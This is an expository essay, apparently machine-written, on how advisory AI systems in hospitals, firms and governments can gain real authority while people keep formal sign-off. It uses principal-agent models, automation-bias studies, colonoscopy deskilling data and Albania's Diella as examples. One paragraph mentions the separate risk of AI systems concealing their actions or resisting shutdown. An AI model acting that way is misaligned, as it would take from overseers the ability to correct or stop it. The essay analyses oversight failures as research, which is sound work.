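# AI decision-support systems, control over organisations and the loss of human autonomy

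## Advisory AI systems and what it means to be in control

A decision-support system, or advisory system, is an AI system that forecasts, ranks or recommends while its principal, the person or body it works for, keeps the right to decide. Organisations use these systems for work too complex for a few people to track, such as managing stock in a supply chain, caseloads in a ministry or beds in a hospital. The system might come to determine what people decide without anyone changing a law, a contract or a job description. The arrangement would still look safe, because a person would still approve everything. If that can happen, it matters who then holds control and whether people lose anything when the decisions improve.

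A group of six hospitals might use an AI system to forecast how many patients will arrive over the coming weeks. From the forecast, the system recommends which wards should take them, which nurses should work which shifts and, once a quarter, how to divide the budget. Managers read the recommendations, and no decision takes effect until a manager signs it. The managers therefore keep formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but they may not have real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided.

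The group is invented, but parts of it exist. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes a tool that forecasts emergency admissions for English hospitals three weeks ahead. Local staff then decide how to allocate their resources. The tool had 170 active users a month across 50 organisations, according to Digital Health's *NHS hospitals using FDP AI tool to predict A&E demand* (2026). NHS AI Lab's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes a project at Kettering General Hospital that added recommendations to forecasts. Staff there had hundreds of beds to manage and too many choices, so the developers designed a tool to predict patient flow and offer bed-allocation options for a human team to consider.

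### Objectives, optimisers and recommendations

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI: a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, "for explicit or implicit objectives". An objective is the measure that developers build or train a system to maximise. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or recommendations that score best on its objective.

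Suppose the hospital group's analysts score each possible plan like this:

score = −(expected hours of waiting) − w × (expected staff cost in pounds)

The weight w is the number of hours of waiting that count as much as one pound. The optimiser estimates the waiting time and cost of every plan and recommends the one with the highest score by putting it at the top of the manager's screen. Suppose plan A means 900 hours of waiting and costs £40,000, while plan B means 1,000 hours and costs £30,000. With w at 0.005, A scores −1,100 and B scores −1,150, so the optimiser recommends A. With w at 0.02, the scores are −1,700 and −1,600, so it recommends B.

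Before any manager saw a bed plan, whoever picked w had already decided how much waiting the group would trade for money. Anything missing from the formula, such as a nurse's third night shift in a row, has no effect on the ranking. An objective can also be implicit. A system trained to imitate past managers has no such formula to read, but its recommendations still favour some outcomes over others.

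### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the managers' position come from engineering, where a control loop links sensors that measure something to actuators that change it. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to a diagram that extends such a loop to include a person. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* borrows a three-way distinction from the debate on military robots. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, but a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human command or oversight.

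Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a test of what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no result, the person is a gate and is "in the loop". If it runs anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch and is "on the loop". For example, a manager is in the loop if a rota needs their signature to take effect, but on the loop if it takes effect at six o'clock unless somebody objects.

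Baum and Laux's test classifies one of Danaher's own examples differently than he does. Danaher imagines a tax authority whose software issues recommendations and even court summonses, which officials then choose whether to carry out, and he calls this human-on-the-loop. Under the test, the officials seem closer to being in the loop, because no summons reaches anyone until they act. The classification depends on whether the process ends at the recommendation or at the act. The hospital group's recommendations appear every morning whatever the managers do, but its decisions need their signatures, so the managers are in the loop for decisions.

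Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. Being in the loop may be a weaker position than oversight, although it sounds stronger. Baum and Laux point out that a mandatory sign-off counts as being in the loop even when it has become routine, but a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is not overseeing the system. In their account, oversight requires someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene when necessary. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this view.

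The time between decisions also matters. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends in-the-loop arrangements for separate decisions with long gaps between them, so that the human can evaluate each one. This would suit quarterly budgets, but probably not hospital bed allocation on a busy January night, when decisions follow each other quickly.

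The confusion is partly historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human prevents harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises action; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. A manager's signature on a rota could serve all three purposes. If the manager signs without reading the rota, the signature still authorises it and may still be used as training data, but the manager catches no mistakes.

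### Control as setting and getting goals

A person's place in the loop does not determine whether that person is in control. Chin and colleagues complain that much of the literature on AI and loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless, and a person who hopes to win the lottery lacks control because they cannot win reliably. Chin and colleagues call whatever sets the goals an entity and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a system, and the two may overlap. The hospital group is an entity, and its wards, staff, money and software make up its system.

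They also express this as a function. For a goal g and a system s, f(g, s) is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably deliver it. An entity is in control of g if it has some s available for which f(g, s) is "yes". It can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other.

Control over an AI system differs from control of the outcomes a person cares about. A hospital manager who can switch the AI off at any moment has very little control of those outcomes if she could not then get patients into beds.

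One objection is that nobody controls social systems. Chin and colleagues cite Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only perturb such systems and should attune themselves to them instead. The reply, which seems right, is that attunement involves watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, which is close to what the definition already counts as control. The definition's main weakness is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that it counts missing a train as losing control. Whether a loss of control in this sense is bad therefore depends on which goal is affected and how much it matters.

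### Four requirements

An entity in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in four levels, from ideals down through strategic and tactical goals to operational ones. For the hospital group, the ideal might be to care for everyone who arrives, the strategic goal to shorten emergency waits within two years, the tactical goal to open a winter ward, and the operational goal to find eleven beds tonight. People can spot a bad operational recommendation within hours, but may not recognise a bad strategic one for years. Chin and colleagues would therefore let AI set operational goals, provided people check them, but at the strategic level they would use AI only for analysis and have people propose the goals. By that standard, a system that recommends how to divide the whole budget may go too far.

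An organisation can easily lose the ability to reset its AI system's goal. If it has paid heavily for a system built around one goal, it may be reluctant to change that goal. It may also be unable to make the change itself. Suppose a healthcare group's board decides that keeping elderly patients near their families now matters more than waiting times. Someone then has to rewrite the system's objective. If only the vendor that trained the model and set its limits can do that, the board may be unable to pursue its new goal.

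The entity's system also needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the hospital group, the forecast provides much of the sensing and the recommendation much of the deciding, while people intervene by moving patients and calling in nurses. The manager's signature is a small step near the end of the loop, and problems can start well before it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app's users, and so cuts services that elderly passengers rely on. A forecast built on attendance records could likewise miss everyone who saw the queue and went home, and the manager who signs would see only the forecast.

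A theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) holds that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. A hospital group that uses an advisory AI system may well have such a model inside the software. If that model is wrong, it matters whether the managers have one of their own.

Control also requires capacity, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, after the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The system's responses must be strong, fast and varied enough to handle whatever disturbs it. Klarna, a payments company, reported that an AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. The company cut back hiring, but service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and it started recruiting people again. The assistant's speed on routine queries had looked like a gain in capacity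 for all queries. A hospital group that lays off its bed planners because software can manage ordinary weeks runs the same risk in a week with influenza and a flooded ward.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. This distinction applies to overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation. If an organisation requires a written justification for every override, managers can still override recommendations as before, but they will probably do so less often.

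Last, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. One part of the hospital software might fill every bed while another cuts overtime. Each serves the group on its own, but together they produce full wards with too few nurses. Strict enforcement is a remedy with a drawback, because wards that must follow every recommendation exactly lose the room to improvise that capacity depends on.

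Chin and colleagues illustrate misaligned goals with a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026. A generative AI tool allegedly supplied a rhyming slogan for a tumbler that the company called a "tank", and the launch fell on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. A boycott followed and the chief executive lost his job. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval, and some signed without opening the attachments. But the slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval, so more careful reading would not have caught it, and the case is weaker evidence about careless signing than it first appears.

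### Whose control, and at what level

Control in this sense always depends on whose control is meant and on the level of the goals. The AI system may give the hospital group's board control of waiting times. A bed manager who used to place patients by her own judgement may lose control of where they go, and a patient may have had no say either before or after the system was introduced.

Loss of control at a low level need not spread upwards. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded but not with five. Giving up some detailed control can even be necessary for control at a higher level, as when a company lets its drivers decide how to drive. A manager who signs tonight's bed list without checking it has not necessarily lost anything important. It is more worrying if nobody in the group checks what the bed lists are optimised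 for.

When one party loses control, another does not necessarily gain it. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Their examples include courts that face AI-generated evidence, which takes little effort to fabricate and a great deal to verify. The court gets worse at reaching its goals, although no machine takes it over. In the hospital group, the system might recommend closing beds just before a surge it failed to forecast, when the managers no longer know how to plan by hand. During the surge, nobody, human or artificial, would be in control of admissions. In other cases control does pass to someone, perhaps to senior executives, the vendor or the system itself.

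Losing control by relying on AI advice is quite different from the best-known fear about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with recovery extremely costly or impossible. It focuses on active loss, in which systems undermine measures meant to restrain them, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. A footnote distinguishes this from passive loss, in which wide adoption of AI weakens human control because people rely on it too heavily for decisions.

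The hospital group faces the passive kind of danger, which requires neither a hostile machine nor a sudden event. Danaher makes a similar distinction. He uses "algocracy" to mean governance in which algorithms structure and constrain how people act, and he explicitly excludes the scenario of computers seizing power. The two dangers can still occur together, since an organisation that has stopped checking its advice would be easier for a system with bad goals to exploit.

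People may lose autonomy as well as the ability to reach a goal. Autonomy is a person's ability to govern their own choices by values and reasons they accept as theirs, though theories differ about what that takes. Only people can have autonomy in this sense, but a company or a government can have control as Chin and colleagues define it. The hospital group could therefore gain control while people inside it lose autonomy. For example, waiting times might fall and the board might meet its targets while a manager signs forty decisions a day that she could not give the reasons for.

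## How an adviser gains real authority without the right to decide

The manager who signs forty decisions a day could refuse any of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an economic model of why someone in her position rarely would, even if she is careful and nobody deceives her. In the model, real authority depends on information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will let it stand if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. The paper's examples include company boards that top executives may dominate, and executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

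Aghion and Tirole had human employees in mind when they distinguished formal from real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction to AI decision support, and argues that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep the right to make the final decision.

### The model

A principal and an adviser must choose one of at least three projects, or none. At first neither knows what any project would bring. Choosing none brings zero. For each of them at least one project would do serious damage, so neither would pick one blindly. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The adviser's favourite gives him a private benefit b, such as easier work or better career prospects, and is worth αB to her on average. The number α, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is called congruence and measures how far the adviser's favourite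 project also serves the principal. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that they prefer the same one.

Both then investigate. The adviser learns what every project would bring with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. The principal learns the same with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises more and more steeply. If she finds out, she picks her favourite and gets B. If only the adviser finds out, he proposes his favourite, she approves it, and she gets αB on average. If neither finds out, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

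payoff = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases in which the adviser has real authority. It assumes that she approves a proposal she cannot assess, because her alternatives are worse. She gets zero if she rejects it, and may hit the damaging project if she picks another blindly. If she approves, she gets αB on average, which is more than zero. So she should approve even if α is only 0.1 and she knows that the adviser chose the project for his own reasons. Low congruence is a reason to investigate harder beforehand, but not to refuse the proposal once she has investigated and learned nothing.

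Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that this result holds because, in their model, the adviser's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. If he might prefer a project that would harm her, but can give her evidence that she can verify, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled that project out. Managers in the hospital group could likewise reject any quarterly budget unless the figures show that every ward keeps a safe number of nurses. They would still not know whether it was the best budget, but they could use their signature to guard against unsafe staffing. If they could not verify the figures, they would lose this power too.

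The principal also chooses how hard to investigate. She does best at the point where a little more investigation costs as much as it brings:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here g′(E) is the rate at which her cost rises with E. The left side is B, which she gets if she knows the payoffs, minus αeB, which she can expect if she leaves the matter to the adviser. That difference shrinks as the adviser becomes more competent or more congruent, so she checks less.

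### A stronger adviser in numbers

Suppose B = 1 and the cost of investigating is E²/2. This cost function is simpler than the one in the original model, where certainty has an infinite cost. The condition above then becomes E = 1 − αe. Suppose also that α = 0.9, and that the principal replaces an adviser who learns the payoffs half the time with one who learns them 99% of the time.

| | No adviser | e = 0.5 | e = 0.99 |
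|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's chance of finding out (E) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Adviser's share of implemented decisions | 0% | 29% | 89% |
| Value of the decisions | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Cost of investigating | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| Principal's net payoff | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Net payoff if α is really 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

With the weaker adviser, the principal makes 55 decisions in a hundred on her own knowledge and approves 22 or 23 that she cannot assess. In the other 22 or 23, nobody knows enough to act. With the stronger adviser, she makes 11 herself and approves 88, and only one goes undecided. In the simplest version of the model, about nine of those 88 approvals differ from what she would have chosen, compared with about two before. She accepts this because she avoids nearly all the effort of investigating and almost nothing goes undecided. Her net payoff rises from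 0.60 to 0.90.

So she gives up most of her real authority, is better off, and would do the same again. If control means reliably reaching one's goals, she may have gained control. But she may end up worse off if she is wrong about α, because she decides how much to investigate based on what she believes about the adviser, while her payoff depends on what the adviser is actually like. If she believes α is 0.9 but it is really a, her net payoff is about 0.40 + 0.225a with the weaker adviser and 0.10 + 0.88a with the stronger one. The two are equal when a is about 0.45. Below that, the stronger adviser leaves her worse off than the weaker one.

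Her mistake about α causes the damage, and the adviser's strength makes it worse. If she had known that α was 0.2, she would have raised E to 0.80 and got 0.52 with the stronger adviser, slightly more than she could get without any adviser.

She can discover the mistake only by comparing the adviser's judgement with her own, and she can do that only when both of them know the payoffs. This happens in about 27% of cases with the weaker adviser and about 11% with the stronger one. The upgrade therefore removes more than half of her opportunities to notice a low α, at a point when a low α does more harm. A sensible principal might investigate some decisions purely to test the adviser. The model leaves this out because it covers a single decision and nobody in it learns from experience.

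### What shifts authority to a subordinate

Aghion and Tirole name six conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority while the boss keeps the right to decide: overload, urgency, lenient rules, reputation, performance measurement and several superiors. Some of these apply to AI better than others.

Overload probably applies best to AI systems. A principal with several subordinates has to divide her attention, and each extra hour of work is harder for her than the last. In the example above, a principal with five such decisions to make instead of one learns the payoffs of each with probability 0.11, even if all her advisers are the weaker kind. Five of these weaker advisers reduce her checking of each decision as much as one excellent adviser does. An AI system can easily cause this overload because it can produce recommendations faster than anyone can read them.

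Aghion and Tirole nevertheless find that the best-run firm in their model always overloads its bosses to some degree. A subordinate works harder on his proposals if he expects them to stand, and he can expect this when his boss is too busy to interfere. This defence of overload mostly fails for AI, since overruling software does not reduce the effort it puts into later proposals.

Aghion and Tirole model urgency by having the boss start investigating only when the proposal arrives, while every delay reduces profit. The shorter the useful life of the decision, the sooner she stops looking. If α is high enough, she signs at once. Decisions about beds on a busy January night fit this description. They also mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, and then usually have time only to accept it. A quarterly budget that reaches the board on the afternoon before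 its meeting is urgent in the same way.

Lenient rules appear in the paper's abstract, but the paper does not model them separately. A footnote suggests how they might work by mentioning rules that restrict what subordinates may do as one way to raise congruence. For an advisory system, such a rule might forbid any rota that gives a nurse three night shifts in a row. With fewer such rules, the ranking depends more on the system's objective.

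Rules for the person receiving the advice seem to matter just as much. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes how workers in healthcare, finance and management experienced AI in their jobs. In the healthcare cases, evaluating and overriding the output was part of normal professional practice. In the management cases, employers expected people to follow the output and justify any departure from it, so it became the default. One worker compared the system to "a new manager". In the finance cases, the system had authority over the decision itself, and staff had to explain that decision to customers. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) argue more generally in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that delegation and organisational rules can give authority to a machine's outputs even if the machine has no human understanding of its role.

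In the paper, reputation means the principal's reputation for leaving subordinates alone in matters that are unimportant to her. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows enough to overrule the subordinate but chooses not to, in order to keep him motivated. Software doesn't need this restraint to stay motivated, but the analysts who maintain it might, if they see managers discard their work every day. An adviser's own good record enters the model separately, through what the principal believes about e and α.

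Performance measurement works through pay, because a firm that can measure results well can reward the subordinate for them. The subordinate then tries harder to find a project, and the boss gains less from checking because part of the profit goes to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's headquarters in the 1980s ran mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. An AI system is not paid, but training may have a similar effect. Developers can train a system on any outcome that a hospital records accurately, and managers may then feel able to leave that outcome to the system. Waiting times are easy to record, but it is hard to record the distress of a patient whom staff moved three times in one night.

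Several superiors may together check less than one would. In the example with the weaker adviser, suppose two equal partners share the profit. Each gets half the benefit of investigating and hopes that the other will do it. The chance that at least one of them finds out the payoffs is then 0.38, compared with 0.55 for a single owner. This can reverse if each further bit of investigation takes much more effort than the last, because several brief investigations may then find out more than one long one. Superiors with different aims, such as directors of nursing, finance and operations who share a bed system, are harder to predict. They may investigate more because they distrust each other's advice, or the subordinate may play them off against each other.

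### Keeping people awake beside a good machine

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss stops checking. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to study what happens to an employee who works beside an AI. In the hospital group, the principal would be the board and the employee a bed manager. The AI learns the payoffs without effort, with a probability that represents its capability, and then recommends what the board prefers. The bed manager has to work to learn the payoffs and has her own preferences. The board chooses whether to give her or the AI the right to decide.

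Her effort falls as the AI improves, whether she or the AI has the right to decide, because the AI more often settles the matter without her. But it falls further if the AI has that right. With the paper's simplest cost function, her chance of learning the payoffs is 1 − C if the AI has the right to decide and 1 − βC if she does, where C is the AI's capability and β measures how well the board's favourite option suits her. If C is 0.8 and β is 0.5, her chance is 0.2 when the AI has the right and 0.6 when she does. Formal authority therefore has some practical value, even next to a very capable adviser, because it gives a person a reason to stay informed. Without it, Athey and colleagues write, an employee is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

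A board might then be better off with no AI than with a moderately good one. Suppose the best option is worth 1 to the board and the bed manager's favourite is worth 0.9. Without an AI, the board gets 0.9. With an AI that has the right to decide and a capability of 0.5, it gets about 0.73, because the manager now works half as hard. The AI's capability has to reach about 0.89 before the board does as well as it did without one. These figures overstate how well the manager does alone, because the simple cost function implies that she always learns the payoffs when she works without an AI. The general result is only that a better AI can hurt the principal if human effort responds strongly enough to it.

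Athey and colleagues derive two odd recommendations from this. Sometimes the principal should choose an "unreliable" AI, one that performs worse than the available technology allows, so that people keep working. Sometimes she should choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to pre-empt them. A hospital would probably not do either on purpose. The model counts only the principal's profit and the employee's benefit, but patients would bear the extra errors. The recommendations are more useful as a measure of how much human effort may be worth. Experiments are needed to measure how much people reduce their effort when they work with a good AI.

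### Checking too little for good reasons

The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model approves because she does not know enough. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that people can rely too much on AI even when they know exactly how good it is. They imagine a rational person who knows the AI's chance of being right about a case and her own chance if she works it out herself. She earns a reward for a correct decision, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and has to make an effort if she does not simply accept the advice. She accepts it whenever

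AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

If the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort costs 0.2, the last term is 0.1, so a person who would be right 90% of the time on her own accepts advice that is right 80% of the time. She has made no reasoning error, and better explanations of the AI's accuracy would not change her mind, because she already knows how accurate it is.

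The gap narrows when the stakes are high compared with the effort, and disappears only when no effort is needed. But the stakes that matter are the decision-maker's own. A patient may lose a great deal from a bad bed plan, while the manager who approved it loses very little. Holstein and colleagues tested one remedy, a bonus for correct independent answers, on 180 people.

In that model a person either accepts the advice or does the work. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), the person reads the advice first and then chooses what else to find out. In the paper's example, treatment is worth 1 to the 30% of patients with a mild condition, 3 to the 10% with a severe one, and −3 to the other 60%, whom it harms. Without an AI, the doctor does some tests before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves 0.120.

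Now an AI system identifies every severe patient without error, and the doctor treats them at once. Among the rest, treatment would help one in three and harm two in three, and further tests are no longer worth their cost to her, so she treats none of them. Although the AI's information is accurate, her decisions are now worth 0.300 per patient, 17.6% less than before, because some mild patients whom tests used to identify now go without a treatment that would have helped them. Yet her net payoff has risen from 0.120 to 0.300, because she has stopped paying for tests.

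Whether this counts as harm depends on who puts in the effort of testing and who bears the consequences of the decisions. If the same person does both, she has gained. If a doctor saves the effort and her patients lose the treatment, she has gained at their expense, which the net figure does not show.

Chen and colleagues prove that the effect also requires at least three possible states of the world, so it cannot happen when, for instance, a patient either has a disease or does not. With three or more states, advice can settle one question and make the person stop asking another. It can also misdirect attention, as in a second example with four categories of patient, where advice shifts the doctor's attention from three high-stakes categories to a routine one, though the value of decisions falls by only about 0.6%. These constructed examples prove that the effect is possible, but they don't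 show how common it is.

Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice exists, there is a way to make advice more and more informative so that decisions first get worse and then get better. The value of the decisions in the table above dips similarly, from 1.00 to 0.75, and then rises to 0.90, although the starting figure of 1.00 comes from the simplified cost. An organisation that has just adopted a moderately good system may be at the bottom of such a dip, yet it will see an improvement if it looks only at the time and effort its staff save.

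### Advisers without interests of their own

Aghion and Tirole's adviser stands to gain from his favourite project, but an AI system arguably does not, because it would not benefit from a promotion or an easier job. One might conclude that its congruence with the principal is 1, and that she can safely approve whatever it proposes.

But the principal's payoff includes α, not the adviser's private benefit, b, and α measures how well the proposed option serves her, whatever the reason it falls short. The hospital group's scoring formula lowers α just as a selfish adviser would, because it left out nurses' consecutive night shifts and its top-ranked plan may therefore not be the one the managers would have wanted.

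Athey and colleagues allow for this. They grant that some people consider AIs easier to control than employees, but point out that someone still has to define the principal's goals and put them into digital form. In one version of their model, the AI recommends the principal's favourite option with probability μ and otherwise something worth less to her. If μ is 0.8 and the inferior option is worth half as much, the AI's congruence is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same figure as in the worked example. Congruence may also vary with circumstances. A formula that suits ordinary weeks could work very badly in a week with a flooded ward, and the principal would probably have based her belief about α on the ordinary weeks.

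The objection is still partly right. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his boss's may withhold information that would help her check his proposal, because he has something to lose if she overrules him. A gap in a formula does not by itself give a forecasting system such a motive, so applying the strategic parts of the model to AI requires a separate argument. The argument about rubber-stamping does not require the adviser to have a motive.

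The people behind the software may also have private interests. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) call relationships between humans and AI "layered", because the company that provides the AI shapes them too. A vendor's limits or commercial aims can lower α by affecting the recommendations, even if the software has no goals of its own.

### Diella, a minister in title

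The hospital group's software may have a great deal of real authority without a title. Albania has tried nearly the reverse. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama's government presented Diella, an avatar that runs on a large language model, as the world's first AI minister. It was to take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Fortune (2025) reports that Rama argued it would help the government work faster and with full transparency. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

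Diella's formal authority was doubtful from the start. According to the newspaper Tirana Times, the presidential decree that appointed Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, quotes a decree that makes Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry, and concludes that the system is not really part of the government. On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to abolish Diella. The headline of 24 ore's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that Diella is an AI platform, not an official.

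Diella has kept its title since the ruling. In November 2026 the "virtual minister" presented a reform of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci*. Much of Diella's visible work is more modest. Gazeta Shqip's *Rama prezanton “Diellën 4.0”, cilat janë risitë* describes a new version, which Rama introduced on 31 October, that carries out services on the government's e-Albania platform when a citizen asks for them.

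Diella's real authority over procurement is harder to judge. Kayser-Bril noted in 2025 that the government had not published how the software would work. He thought it would probably at least partly decide which bids win, and he warned that insiders could favour a bidder by changing the code or tampering with the training data. Those insiders would then hold the real authority. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators were looking into the agency that developed Diella over alleged bid-rigging. The allegation is not evidence that anyone manipulated Diella.

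Rama still describes procurement run entirely by AI as an aim, according to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, which covers his appearance at a forum in Paris in November 2026. If Albania achieves this aim and officials approve awards they cannot assess, Aghion and Tirole's model implies that the officials will have lost real authority over those awards, even though the court has ruled that Diella holds no office.

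## When people stop judging the advice they receive

A manager who approves a budget she cannot assess, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, has still made a judgement about her adviser. People may also stop judging the adviser, and a signed approval looks the same in both cases. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would notice bad advice and reject it.

Warranted deference, automation bias and loss of skill can look alike to an observer. Deference means adopting a recommendation because of its source instead of one's own assessment. It is warranted when the source is more reliable than the person and somebody would find out if that changed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it to be wrong. A person with this bias could notice the mistake but doesn't, or notices it and goes along anyway. A person who has lost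 the relevant skill may be unable to see the mistake even when looking carefully.

Someone who rejected every recommendation would pass this test without using any judgement. So it also matters how often a person follows correct advice. If she follows correct and incorrect advice equally often, she is not judging it.

### Deference and automation bias in breast screening

A Swedish breast-screening trial gives a good case for deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would reveal what the readers had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the extra detection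 did not come with more missed cancers.

A radiologist who relies on this system has good reason to, but that reason comes from the trial and not from her ability to catch the system's mistakes in a particular image. If the system got worse, a rise in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds might reveal the decline before she noticed it. Whether a person is justified in deferring to a system can therefore depend on other people checking it.

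Without such a check, even careful people can rely on a bad system. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. In a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so the pattern was hard for them to notice.

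In automation bias, people follow a system's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

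These figures probably overstate the danger in an ordinary clinic. The researchers invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a real system would, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

People can also make mistakes when a machine gives no warning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of omission in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided.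 The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. A bed manager could make the same kind of mistake if she stopped looking for shortages that the forecast had not flagged.

Knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases. Half of them received advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and Sánchez reports that this group reasoned less accurately than the others, whose advice had no errors. All the physicians had taken the training, so the trial does not show whether it reduced the effect of the errors.

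The bias may also apply to advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. An AI system might still do more harm than a human expert, because it can give the same wrong advice to every ward at once.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without the software once they had become used to it.

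Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021. From then on, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues used past records to compare 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

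The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

The main difficulty is that the two groups of patients may have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they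 could not fully adjust for these differences.

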